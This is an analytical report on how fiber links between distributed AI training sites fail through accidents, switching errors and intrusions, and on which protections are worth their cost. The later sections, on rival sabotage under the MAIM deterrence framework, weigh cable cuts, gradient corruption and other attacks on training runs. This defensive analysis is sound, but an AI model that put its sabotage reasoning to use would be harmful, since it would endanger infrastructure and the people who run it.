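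David Brewster, an Australian security researcher, told the broadcaster ABC that Russia and China were fairly obviously responsible for many recent breaks, though he accepted that it was hard to be certain in some cases. A high rate of faults supports that view in general but doesn't show which breaks were deliberate.

On December 31, 2025, Finland seized the cargo ship Fitburg, which was sailing from Russia to Israel, over damage to two telecommunications cables between Helsinki and Estonia. In June 2026 police referred four suspects to prosecutors but named no motive, according to MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026). *Four suspects identified in Finland undersea cable damage investigation* (James, 2026) notes that this was the second Finnish case involving a dragged anchor to reach prosecutors.

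Proof of intent is rare, but in June 2025 a Taiwanese court convicted the Chinese captain of the freighter Hong Tai 58 of deliberately damaging a cable between Taiwan and the Penghu Islands and sentenced him to three years in prison. The conviction did not establish whether the Chinese government ordered the damage.

Nikolich and Gallo describe a covert Russian exercise in the Arctic in spring 2026, in which submersibles practiced deploying a weapon against the two cables between Norway and Svalbard. British, Norwegian and American forces tracked and disrupted the exercise. It damaged no cables, but if the account is right, it is better evidence of a plan to attack cables than most actual breaks are.

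### Which training runs need to cross an ocean

None of the large training networks described so far depends on an undersea cable. Microsoft's first two Fairwater sites, all 23 sites in Epoch AI's example, and the four regions in Google DeepMind's test of Decoupled DiLoCo are in the United States. Google has not disclosed the distances between the data centers that trained Gemini. For the known designs, a cable break would therefore take a land crew hours to repair, rather than the weeks a ship needs.

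A synchronous training run the size of Epoch AI's example could hardly span an ocean. Each of its links carries 6,000 trillion bits per second in each direction. The Indigo West cable was designed for about 36 trillion, so carrying one link's traffic would take around 167 such cables.

Training with DiLoCo or a similar method could easily continue over a backup route after a cable break. Google DeepMind trained a model across four regions that exchanged data at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. When the Australia–Singapore Cable broke, Vocus set up a replacement path between Japan and Guam that carried 100 gigabits per second, 20 times the top rate in DeepMind's run. A developer training a model of similar size across sites in Australia and Asia could have continued with a small share of that capacity. The detour would have added roughly a tenth of a second to each exchange, which matters little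 if the sites train for many steps between exchanges.

Projects that train models over the public internet, with volunteers or small companies in several countries, are the most likely to use undersea cables. They send relatively little data and can usually reroute it. Reinforcement learning also suits an overseas site, because the site can keep producing attempts while its connection is down. But if a country's last cable fails, a site there may have to work alone for weeks. With exchanges every 40 minutes, it would miss almost 1,700 of them during a 47-day repair, and its separate copy of the model would probably be of little use by the end.

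## Switching failures that disconnect intact cables

A data center can lose contact with every other site even when all its fiber is intact. The equipment at the ends of each cable controls what is sent through it, and one wrong command can make that equipment stop using ten cables as easily as one.

### What happens at the ends of a cable

Optical devices turn data into light and back. Switches pass data between machines or along prearranged paths, and routers choose among the paths that connect different sites and networks. Each router uses a table that lists the outgoing link for each group of destination addresses. Suppose site A has two cables to site B, one beside a railroad and one beside a highway. If the entry for B disappears from A's table, the router discards everything addressed to B, even though both cables still work.

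Routers announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach, and the neighbors add those addresses to their tables. When a router withdraws an announcement, its neighbors delete the entry. Networks that belong to different companies exchange these announcements through a shared set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). In February 2026, a change at the internet company Cloudflare accidentally withdrew some customers' addresses from the internet (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). In January, a Cloudflare router in Miami had announced too much, which drew in other networks' traffic for 25 minutes and congested some of Cloudflare's own links (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*).

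Routers work out routes among themselves, as Baran's stations did, but a large operator has too many routers to adjust by hand, so it uses central software to configure them, install updates and take equipment out of service for repair. Two cables that share no trench, bridge or building can therefore depend on the same program.

If two cables are each out of service 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and fail independently, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If the software that controls them fails for five hours once every ten years, that adds an average of 30 minutes of outage a year, nearly 60 times as much.

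Doing without a central program would not eliminate the risk, because faults can also spread from router to router. The Canadian carrier Rogers's network failed in 2022 after somebody deleted a filter from its distribution routers, which then flooded the core of the network with routing data. According to heise online's *Network management for dummies*, the core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they failed within minutes.

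### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook's backbone, the private network that joins its data centers, had tens of thousands of miles of fiber in 2021. On October 4 the company disconnected all of it by accident, and its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) published an account the next day, which gives this sequence:

1. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command intended to assess how much backbone capacity was available.
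2. An audit program was supposed to stop harmful commands, but it had a bug and let this one through.
3. The command took down every connection in the backbone, which cut the data centers off from one another and from the internet.
4. Smaller Facebook sites run the servers that translate web names into numerical addresses, a job called DNS. These servers had a standing rule to withdraw their own addresses if they lost contact with the data centers, and all of them did so.
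5. Nobody outside could now look up Facebook's addresses, although the DNS servers themselves still worked.

The rule in the fourth step makes sense when one site has a bad connection, since users can go to another site. But every site followed the same rule, so losing the backbone made them all withdraw at once. The MX planners' rule for silent missiles had a similar flaw, because the right response to silence depends on its cause.

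Facebook's engineers could not repair the network remotely because their normal access ran over it. Their out-of-band access, a separate way to reach equipment when the main network is down, was also down. Many of the tools for investigating an outage needed DNS. The company had to send people to the data centers, where strict security delayed them in getting inside and then in changing the routers, which Facebook had deliberately made hard to modify.

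Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band access failed. Hank (2021), writing on a mailing list for network operators, asked whether that access had also relied on DNS. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit program, a spokesman had nothing to add to the published account.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook brought the load back gradually. Individual data centers had been drawing tens of megawatts less than usual, and turning everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook used experience from drills in which it had deliberately shut down whole regions. A stalled training run could produce much larger power swings, because the sites in Epoch AI's example draw hundreds of megawatts each and would all stop and restart together in a synchronous run.

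### Microsoft's West US outage of July 23, 2026

Nearly five years later, Microsoft cut off one of its cloud regions in much the same way. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes the company's review of the outage at length.

The work began as a repair to a single optical device. Microsoft's software for calculating which equipment a repair will affect had a defect that made it list every optical device on the routes out of one data center. A second program was supposed to confirm that at least one of the two redundant paths would stay open, but it approved the request because it tested each device separately.

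Suppose each path uses four devices, and the request lists all eight. The program tests each device separately, checking whether the data center would stay connected without it. Every test passes because the other seven devices are working, so the request passes. A correct test would remove all eight together and show that no path is left.

The routes disappeared at 14:44 UTC. Physical links still appeared healthy, and the symptoms looked like a problem between Microsoft and outside networks. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but did not connect the outage with the repair, because only the preparations for it had run. An automatic system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but failed because it needed the connection that the outage had broken.

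According to *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026), engineers took three hours to find the cause, then reversed the change in 41 minutes, from 17:45 to 18:26. The last services recovered at 19:41. Traffic that stayed inside the region was unaffected.

As at Facebook, a safety check let through a command it was meant to block, and recovery depended on the network that had failed. The damage was smaller in 2026 mainly because the command reached one region instead of the whole backbone.

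If a site lost its connections for the same 3 hours and 42 minutes during a synchronous training run of the size in Epoch AI's example, the outage would waste roughly $15 million to $19 million of equipment time, unless the other sites continued without that site. With DiLoCo and exchanges every 40 minutes, the site would miss five or six exchanges.

An earlier incident allows a rough comparison between a broken cable and a mistake in controlling the repair. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2025), a customer's copy of another Microsoft review, describes how a drilling crew hit fiber serving part of the East US region on March 18, 2025. A router there was already down for maintenance, but traffic loss peaked at only 0.02 percent because the network moved most of the data to other paths.

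A tool should then have taken all the damaged capacity out of service, but it failed on some devices and raised no alarm. Almost ten hours after the cut, as the fiber provider repaired individual strands, recovery software sent traffic back to those devices before they had enough capacity. Loss peaked at 0.55 percent, about 27 times the earlier figure, and congestion spread to neighboring parts of the region. Both figures are small and this is one incident, but restoring a link too early can be worse than leaving it off.

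Planned maintenance seems to be a common trigger. Surfing Complexity's *Verizon outage report predictions* found it in all four large carrier outages it considered, although the evidence for one was a Reddit post.

### Salt Typhoon and the cable that T-Mobile cut

An intruder who controls a router can use the same functions that operators misuse by accident. The hacking group commonly called Salt Typhoon, which US officials say is backed by the Chinese government, broke into telecommunications carriers. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued a joint warning about activity that overlaps with the group's (CISA, 2025).

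*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a warning published by the FBI's internet crime center (IC3), describes attackers who often modify routers to keep long-term access and who use trusted connections to move into other networks. They focus on major carriers' large backbone routers and on routers at the edges of carriers' and customers' networks, according to a passage quoted in National Law Review's *CISA Issues Advisory on Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2025). The National Security Agency linked the activity to three Chinese companies that supply China's intelligence service and military.

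The campaign reportedly reached at least 200 organizations in 80 countries. Its known purpose was espionage, including collecting phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. None of these accounts describes the group shutting down a carrier's links. But an intruder who can change a router's settings can usually make it stop forwarding data, so an intruder with long-term access could do so later.

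In November 2024, T-Mobile said that attackers had tried to enter through another provider's network, that it had quickly cut the connection, and that it could not say for certain who the attackers were. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported how T-Mobile had cut the connection. According to Underhill's summary of the story, *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* (2026), the security team searched for months before noticing unusual activity on an internal system and tracing it to the other provider's router. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and physically cut the cable.

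In its own later report, T-Mobile attributed the attempt to Salt Typhoon. The attackers had impersonated a trusted router at the edge of the network, and the company says it stopped them before they reached customers' calls or messages. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the report has too little technical detail for outsiders to verify this.

Cutting the cable worked without relying on any software the intruders might have controlled. T-Mobile could also do without that connection, whereas a synchronous training run with only one route between its sites needs that route.

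Removing an intruder's access permanently is harder. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan congressional report that found three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States after the government tried to push them out. The House report ties their remaining presence to the Salt Typhoon hack.

### Defenses and their limits

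A separate management network lets engineers reach routers when the main network fails. It needs its own fiber or radio link, address lookup and staff login system. Facebook's experience suggests that operators should test it by switching the main network off, since a hidden dependency may not show up otherwise. A separate network also gives intruders another way in. Facebook thought slower recovery from a rare outage was worth accepting for better everyday security, but a company whose data centers lose millions of dollars an hour while idle might choose differently.

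Equipment can also keep working without instructions for a while. On September 30, 2026, a Microsoft control system became overloaded, and some gateways that link customers' own networks to its cloud could not retrieve their settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, these gateways loaded locally stored copies of the last settings known to work. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), they recovered more than three and a half hours before the wider incident ended. Old settings can be wrong if the network has changed since, but connections between a few training sites probably change less often than those of a public cloud.

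Applying a change in stages, starting with a small part of the network, limits the damage from a bad command. Cloudflare adopted this method for configuration updates after two outages, with an automatic return to the old settings if any stage fails. The method depends on detecting a fault before the next stage starts. In February 2026, Microsoft applied a faulty security policy region by region, but a defective health check let it spread quickly to many regions. In the September incident, some gateways showed as healthy before they had recovered their routes. The update then moved on to their backups, so both gateways in a redundant pair were out of action at once.

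A flaw may also stay hidden until a change reaches a large or busy site. An update that disrupted Microsoft's East US region in April 2026 had caused no trouble in testing or in the regions that received it earlier. Microsoft reversed the update in stages, which was safer than doing it all at once but prolonged the incident to almost 12 hours.

Buying equipment from more than one maker protects against a flaw in one maker's software. Suppose each maker's routers have a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker take control. If both routes use the same maker, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of being able to stop both. If each route uses a different maker and the flaws are independent, that chance falls to 1 percent. But the chance of getting into at least one route rises to 19 percent, so using two makers is better against sabotage than against spying. It also requires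 more spare parts and staff who know both systems, and it would not have helped in West US if the same program had sent the same command to both kinds of device.

Independent control deals with that problem more directly. Each route has its own control program, staff accounts and update schedule, so no single command can change both. Before accepting a repair, one route's controller can check that real traffic is flowing on the other. This requires some contact between the two controllers, which should be as simple as possible so that a fault in one does not spread. Limiting how much routing data each router accepts would guard against a flood like the one at Rogers. Even a dedicated fiber network, such as Microsoft's for AI traffic, can share control software with other networks.

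Authentication protects against forged commands and altered data. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. A 128-bit tag adds about 1 percent to a typical 1,500-byte packet. On the training link, tags would let sites reject deliberately altered updates as well as accidentally damaged ones. On the management network, tags would stop an outsider from posing as the control system, but not an intruder who had taken over the real one and its keys. Tags also don't prevent mistakes, because the messages involved can be genuine, as were Facebook's command, Microsoft's repair request and the signals from the malfunctioning Minuteman control center in 2010.

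## Which protections carry over, and what they would cost

Separate control programs and authenticated messages protect a training network from bad commands, but the data still needs another path when a cable breaks. Missile planners had several ways to provide a backup path. In the table below, the training figures come from Epoch AI's example of 23 sites and a 72-trillion-parameter model. The DiLoCo column assumes 500 local steps per round and 4 bits per parameter.

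| | Launch order to Minuteman or MX | Synchronous training | Training with DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to deliver | 20 to 1,200 bits, perhaps only once | 1,150 terabits every five seconds for 100 days | 288 terabits every 40 minutes |
| Deadline | Minutes, during an attack | A quarter of a second, to limit the slowdown to 5 percent | Several minutes, with some slowdown |
| Tolerable interruption | Under half an hour, if missiles must launch before warheads land | Any length, at $100 million to $120 million a day | Up to 40 minutes at little cost, then a growing loss of useful work |
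| Other ways to carry it | Radio, aircraft, satellites | Only fiber of similar capacity | Leased lines, perhaps satellites |
| Repair | None during an attack | About 13 hours for a cut on land, several hours for a switching failure | The same |

The lower figure for a launch order comes from *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a 1981 chapter on the MX by the Office of Technology Assessment. The chapter pointed out that 20 bits can distinguish more than a million orders (2²⁰), which is plenty if the missiles already store the attack plans. The order in use is reportedly longer.

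### Hardened cable

The Air Force buried Minuteman's cables and control centers so that they could survive nearby nuclear explosions. For cables between AI training sites, the main threat is digging. Burying them deeper or running them through steel pipe would reduce that risk, but wouldn't protect the amplifier huts above ground or guard against a faulty command.

Hardening is also poor value over long distances. If it doubled the cost of digging Epoch AI's 4,800 km route, it would add about $255 million. A second cable of the same length along different roads would cost about $290 million and would help with almost any kind of break in the first. Hardening makes more sense over short stretches where two routes have to run close together, such as on a bridge.

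### Satellites and other unlike media

Minuteman crews could receive an order by cable, satellite and several kinds of radio. For synchronous training, no other medium comes close to fiber's capacity. Starlink's *Progress 2025*, a report on SpaceX's satellite internet service, reports that the company added more than 270 terabits per second of capacity to the whole constellation that year. One link in Epoch AI's loop carries 6,000 terabits per second in each direction.

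Newer satellites do little to change this. CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship* reported that the first of a larger type reached orbit on September 28, 2026. According to Starlink's *Network Update*, each can in principle send over one terabit per second to the ground and receive over 200 gigabits per second from it. A data center has to send as much as it receives, so replacing one fiber link would take up to 30,000 of these satellites, all within view of the same site.

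DiLoCo needs far less capacity. The next table shows how long a site would take to send one 288-terabit update if it had the whole connection to itself. TeraWave is a planned network that Blue Origin is offering to data centers as an alternative to separate fiber routes where those are expensive or slow to build.

| Connection | Published capacity | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink Community Gateway | 10 gigabits per second | 8 hours |
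| TeraWave by radio | Up to 144 gigabits per second | At least 33 minutes |
| All the receiving capacity of one new Starlink satellite | Over 200 gigabits per second | Just under 24 minutes |
| TeraWave by laser | Up to 6 terabits per second | At least 48 seconds |

Only the Community Gateway is an established service. Blue Origin plans to start launching TeraWave satellites in the last quarter of 2027. Clouds could interrupt any laser link that ends on the ground, which is why the Office of Technology Assessment ruled such links out in 1981.

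Satellite links would already work for training smaller models. Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter training run across four regions used 2 to 5 gigabits per second, less than one Starlink Community Gateway provides. Starlink says a gateway in Nome, Alaska, kept critical infrastructure connected for months in 2025 after an undersea cable broke and weather prevented repairs.

For a very large model, satellites are best used to carry short messages about which sites are working and what they should do next. This would be cheap. In 1981, satellite terminals for all the MX shelters would have cost about $500 million, at $100,000 each, but a training network with 23 sites needs only 23 terminals.

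### Airborne relays

Airborne relays are the protection least useful for training. An aircraft could reach a ground station about 200 miles away and another aircraft about 400 miles away, so a chain of them could link distant sites, but the link would be slow. By the Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb, a radio signal carries data at about a tenth of its frequency, which gives 300 megabits per second at 3 gigahertz, the top of the band these aircraft used. At that rate, one 288-terabit update would take 11 days.

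Modern radios carry more data than that, but the aircraft planned for the MX could stay airborne for only about 14 hours, and a training run lasts months. The Air Force accepted the low capacity and high running costs because a moving aircraft is hard to hit. A company whose cable is cut can send its short messages by telephone or satellite instead.

### Mesh routing

Baran's idea of giving each station several neighbors and choosing a path after the damage works over fiber links just as it did between microwave towers. But the spare paths must have enough capacity, and the software has to rearrange the exchange of gradients to suit the remaining links.

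Flooding, Minuteman's simpler method, would be much too slow. If each of the 23 sites sent its full gradient both ways around the loop until every other site had a copy, each link would carry 11 gradients in each direction. Every exchange would then take about 2.1 seconds, nearly half as long as the training step itself, instead of 0.2 seconds.

The 1981 MX design used a radio version of flooding. Each shelter's buried antenna had an effective power of only about two watts, so the surviving shelters would have repeated each status message in unison to strengthen the signal. This method suits short messages that many nodes can repeat identically. In training, each site produces a different and very large gradient, so the sites have to add the gradients together as they pass them on.

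### Standing rules for isolated units

The Office of Technology Assessment described a version of the MX missiles' rule for covering each other's targets. Each of the 200 missiles had a number and a set of targets ranked by importance, with the most important set assigned to missile 1. If missile 1 reported a fault or stopped reporting, missile 200 would take over its targets. Missile 199 would do the same for missile 2, and so on, so the least important targets would go uncovered.

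Standing rules are safer in AI training than in nuclear command because operators can undo a mistake in training, whereas nobody can recall a missile. If two isolated groups of sites both decide to continue the official run, the company discards one group's work and loses some computing time. Training sites can therefore have much more freedom to act alone than launch crews, whose rules had to prevent any launch the president had not ordered.

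One useful rule is for sites to wait for the link to return until they have lost as much work as changing their training method would lose, and then switch. If the change would lose 12 minutes of work, sites that wait 12 minutes and then switch lose at most 24 minutes. Had they known the break would be long, they would have switched at once and lost 12. For a shorter break, waiting was the right choice. The sites therefore never lose more than twice the minimum, however long the break lasts, provided that training runs at nearly full speed after the switch.

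A network can benefit from having only a few independent units. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated individual failures among 1.2 million chips. The training run made progress 59 percent of the time when organized as a single unit, 90 percent with two units, and 99 percent with four.

### What more routes would cost

Communications were a small part of the cost of most ways to base the MX, and the same is true of Epoch AI's network. The next table shows the cost of adding links to the loop of 23 sites, assuming the new links have the same capacity and average length as the existing ones. The cost covers fiber, digging and switches, and the last column compares it with the $90 billion for buildings.

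| Redundancy level | Links | Fewest cuts that can isolate a site | Cost | Share of building cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 2 | $410 million | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 35 | 3 | $620 million | 0.7% |
| 2 | 46 | 4 | $820 million | 0.9% |
| 3 | 69 | 6 | $1.2 billion | 1.4% |

Level three looks cheap, but several things could raise the price:

- **Length.** The loop mostly joins sites that are close together, so most added links will be longer. One way to reach level three is to connect each site to the next three on both sides. Links that skip one site could be twice as long as the present average of 209 km, and links that skip two could be three times as long. In total the network could need 28,800 km of cable instead of 14,400, and would then cost about $2.1 billion.
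- **Lasers and receivers.** At the earlier assumption of $5,000 each, these would add about $5.2 billion if every link had full capacity. The level-three network would then cost at least $6.4 billion, or 2.7 percent of the $240 billion for buildings and servers.
- **Fiber supply.** Even at the shorter length, the network would need about 2.6 million fiber miles, more than 20 times what Microsoft says it added in a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reported on November 11, 2026, that a Ukrainian drone company was facing a tenfold price rise. The thin fiber that drones trail behind them is a different product. But if buried cable also became ten times as expensive, the material for level three would cost about $960 million instead of $96 million.
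- **Permits.** Epoch AI expects permits for construction across state lines to be complicated to arrange. A network with three times as many routes needs many more of them, and a delay could be more costly than the digging.

Amplifiers matter less. Epoch AI left them out, but estimates that they cost only $500 to $1,000 per kilometer.

Baran's finding that level three was enough also came from a grid of 324 stations. With only 23 sites, the result depends much more on which ones fail. A training run that lost half its sites would lose about half its computing power, even if the remaining sites had perfect connections.

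To guard against accidents, a developer needs far less than level 3. If each link is down 1 percent of the time, the invented figure used earlier, going to level 1.5 with well-placed links would cut the expected time that the network is split during a 100-day run from about two days to about three minutes.

All these calculations assume that the links fail independently, so the best place to start is where they share a trench. In the earlier example, five shared miles at each site gave a 9 percent chance of an accident that isolated a site during the run. Digging a separate five-mile entrance at all 23 sites would cost:

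115 miles × 1.6 km per mile × $60,000 per km ≈ $11 million

If any isolated site stopped the whole run and each repair took 13 hours, the shared trenches would cost an average of $5 million to $6 million per run, so separate entrances would pay for themselves in about two runs.

The 46 extra links for level three are much harder to justify. They cost at least $820 million, while the accidents that would still occur on separate routes would cost only about $1 million per run on average. To recover their cost over five years of back-to-back runs, the extra links would have to prevent about ten hours of complete stoppage in every run. A developer would buy them only if it expected repeated attacks or one very long interruption.

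### A cheaper fallback

A developer could instead lease ordinary lines from telecommunications carriers and change the training method when the main links fail. The switch would go roughly like this:

1. The sites agree, over the internet or by satellite, on the last step they all completed.
2. Each site stores a copy of the parameters from that step as the starting point for DiLoCo.
3. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data. Its batches average about 48 million tokens, instead of the 1.1 billion that all the sites processed together.
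4. The sites exchange their updates over the leased lines and merge them.
5. After crews repair the fiber, every site loads an identical copy of the merged model and returns to synchronous training.

The smaller batches are not unusual. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. But the software would have to adjust the size of each training step to match the batch size.

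If two cuts divide the loop, fast fiber still connects the sites within each group. Each group could then train synchronously as one unit and use DiLoCo only to exchange updates with the other group. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using two links in a similar way for submarines, some of which would rise after a short radio order to receive longer instructions by satellite.

The capacity of the leased lines determines how often the groups can merge. At 4 bits per parameter:

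72 trillion × 4 bits = 288 terabits

| Leased capacity in each direction | Time to send one update | Training steps in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 48 minutes | 600 |
| 1 terabit per second | 4.8 minutes | 60 |
| 2.5 terabits per second | 1.9 minutes | 24 |

Each site also has to receive the merged result. With 40-minute rounds and a one-terabit-per-second line, sites that waited for both transfers would be idle about a fifth of the time, or about 70 percent of the time at 100 gigabits per second.

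Sending the model in fragments during training would avoid most of the waiting. If the sites divide it into 24 fragments, each takes 12 seconds to send at one terabit per second. The round trip then takes about five training steps, which is the longest delay the Streaming DiLoCo paper recommended. At 100 gigabits per second, the delay would be 50 steps. One terabit per second therefore looks like a reasonable minimum for a model of this size, even though it is only one six-thousandth of the main link's capacity.

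Sending fewer bits per parameter would shorten the transfer but carries more risk. Reddy found that a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated one-bit updates early in training. Using one bit per parameter would cut the transfer at 100 gigabits per second from 48 minutes to 12. But the same format failed on the much smaller network that Reddy trained to completion.

Another advantage of leased lines over extra links in the company's own network is that the carrier controls them with its own software and staff. A command that disconnected every private link, as one did at Facebook in 2021, would probably leave the leased lines working. They may still share a conduit with the main cable, so the developer has to ask where each line runs.

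### Changing method in the middle of a run

Experiments provide some support for switching from synchronous training to DiLoCo. In the main test of the original method, Douillard and colleagues trained the model normally for 24,000 steps, then used DiLoCo for the remaining 64,000. They also tried switching after 12,000 and 48,000 steps, and using DiLoCo from the start. Switching at any point up to 24,000 steps gave similar final results. Prediction errors rose briefly after the switch and then fell again. The researchers attributed the rise to the way they restarted the step size.

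These tests used a model with only 150 million parameters, which one worker trained before the switch and eight trained afterward. The extra computing could have hidden some of the harm. In a real outage, the amount of computing would stay the same or fall.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also started DiLoCo from models trained normally with large batches. DiLoCo did not consistently improve them, as the researchers had hoped it would, but that is less discouraging for a fallback, which only has to avoid making the model much worse.

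Other work deals with parts of the problem. *AutoLoCo* (2026) changes the number of local steps during a run, while the original DiLoCo keeps it fixed. A fallback could use the same idea to merge less often when a leased line is slow. *DynaTrain* (2026) changes how a running job divides its work among machines, and tracks the examples each group has processed so that training neither skips nor repeats any. A switch to DiLoCo would need the same bookkeeping, but DynaTrain does not make that switch.

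Returning to synchronous training may be harder. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot model of about 550 million parameters with DiLoCo, then used synchronous training for the later stages. The model did about as badly on a test of chat ability as one trained with DiLoCo throughout. The researchers suspect DiLoCo had changed the model in ways later training could not repair. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, however, reports that its method did not reduce what models could learn in later stages.

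The two results may differ because of the methods, the settings or the models. Both come from runs that used DiLoCo for the whole first stage of training. Using it for a few days in the middle of a long synchronous run would probably do less damage, but none of these experiments tested that. Before relying on the fallback, a developer could test it by switching a medium-sized run to DiLoCo for two days, switching it back, and comparing the finished model with one from an uninterrupted run.

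## Would a rival attack the links?

Repeated attacks are a real possibility under MAIM, and they might justify tripling the number of fiber routes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents MAIM both as a forecast of how rival governments will behave and as a policy for keeping the peace between them.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it well ahead of the others might develop weapons that overcome their nuclear deterrents. If the country lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Both risks give rivals a reason to stop the project, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage it before it is finished. A government that foresees this may decide not to race.

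They describe five kinds of action, in rising order of severity:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the model, its training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
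4. **Physical attacks.** A government destroys data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** A government threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

They want large data centers in remote places, for the same reason that the superpowers kept missile silos away from big cities. They argue against burying the data centers, because that could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get into a buried center.

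Neither the list nor the advice on location mentions the fiber between sites, although remote data centers that train together would need a lot of it. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest when they suggest that hackers could corrupt gradients, which travel over that fiber.

### The case for cutting fiber

Few published works seem to treat inter-site links as the weak point. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, mentions fiber in only one example. The review lists six things China might do to slow American AI, ending with high-altitude nuclear explosions. The second mildest is untraceable sabotage, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage power connections. Delaney doesn't estimate how much a cut would achieve, so the arguments for and against attacking the links are reconstructed from the engineering.

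Fiber is an attractive target because it is too long to guard completely. In Epoch AI's example, a company can fence the 23 sites but not the 4,800 km of cable. If the software needed every site, two cuts in different links would stop the whole run, and a 13-hour repair would waste $54 million to $65 million of equipment time. Making the cuts would cost very little and need not hurt anyone.

A deliberate cut can also be mistaken for an accident. At the old US break rate, the network would have about 2.5 accidental cuts in a 100-day run, with an 11 percent chance of five or more. An attacker could add one or two without making the total look unusual.

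But the run stops only if two links are broken at once, and accidents on separate routes would cause that in only about 3 percent of runs. If it happened twice in one run, the developer would have good reason to suspect sabotage. A rival that spaced out its cuts to make them look accidental would therefore do little damage. This protection disappears where two cables share a trench, because a single accident could break both.

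If the sites don't authenticate the data they exchange, an intruder in the switching equipment might do more harm than someone who digs up a cable, because altered gradients can spoil a model while the run appears to continue normally. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without interference, which makes such attacks harder to detect.

### The case for attacking something else

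Crews can usually repair a land cable within a day, but a rival trying to prevent superintelligence needs a delay of months. Delaney counts Chinese sabotage as effective only if it sets American AI back by at least six months. If each break lasted 13 hours, the attacker would have to stop the run about 340 times to cause that delay, usually with two cuts each time. If half the computing power kept working during each break, the attacker would have to cause about 680 breaks. Long before then, the developer would have hired guards, dug new routes or switched to DiLoCo over leased lines.

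Breaks at sea last longer, but none of the large training networks with published locations depends on an undersea cable.

Other parts of an AI project take much longer to replace than the links. Utilities can take years to connect a very large load to the grid. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney's list also includes assassinating leading researchers, whose knowledge a company could not quickly replace.

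Cutting fiber might still make sense for a government that wanted to delay a training run by a few days at a decisive moment, or to send a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments start with mild sabotage to show "rising discomfort" and then escalate. A cable cut is mild, and crews can repair it. But a cut disguised as an accident doesn't work as a warning, because the developer won't recognize it as one. The attacker could privately admit responsibility, but would then lose deniability, the main advantage of attacking a cable.

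### What attackers chose in 2026

Governments attacked data centers directly in two wars in 2026. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage.

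In July, Iran said it had hit Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). Amazon data centers in both countries were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). A cut land cable takes about 13 hours to repair. Some of the delay at the data centers may be due to the danger of further attacks rather than the difficulty of the repairs.

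Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two shut down completely and the third lost part of its equipment. According to *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (Meduza, 2026), it was unclear after the first strike whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center or at the machine-tool plant whose grounds it shares. President Volodymyr Zelensky then called attacks on Russian data centers retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers since late September.

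Yandex's experience also shows how links help a company survive the loss of a site, though they are less useful when few undamaged sites remain. After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other data centers, although its network connectivity fell to around 70 percent of normal, according to Antoniuk's earlier story, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). After the third strike, it advised cloud customers not to rely only on switching between its own facilities.

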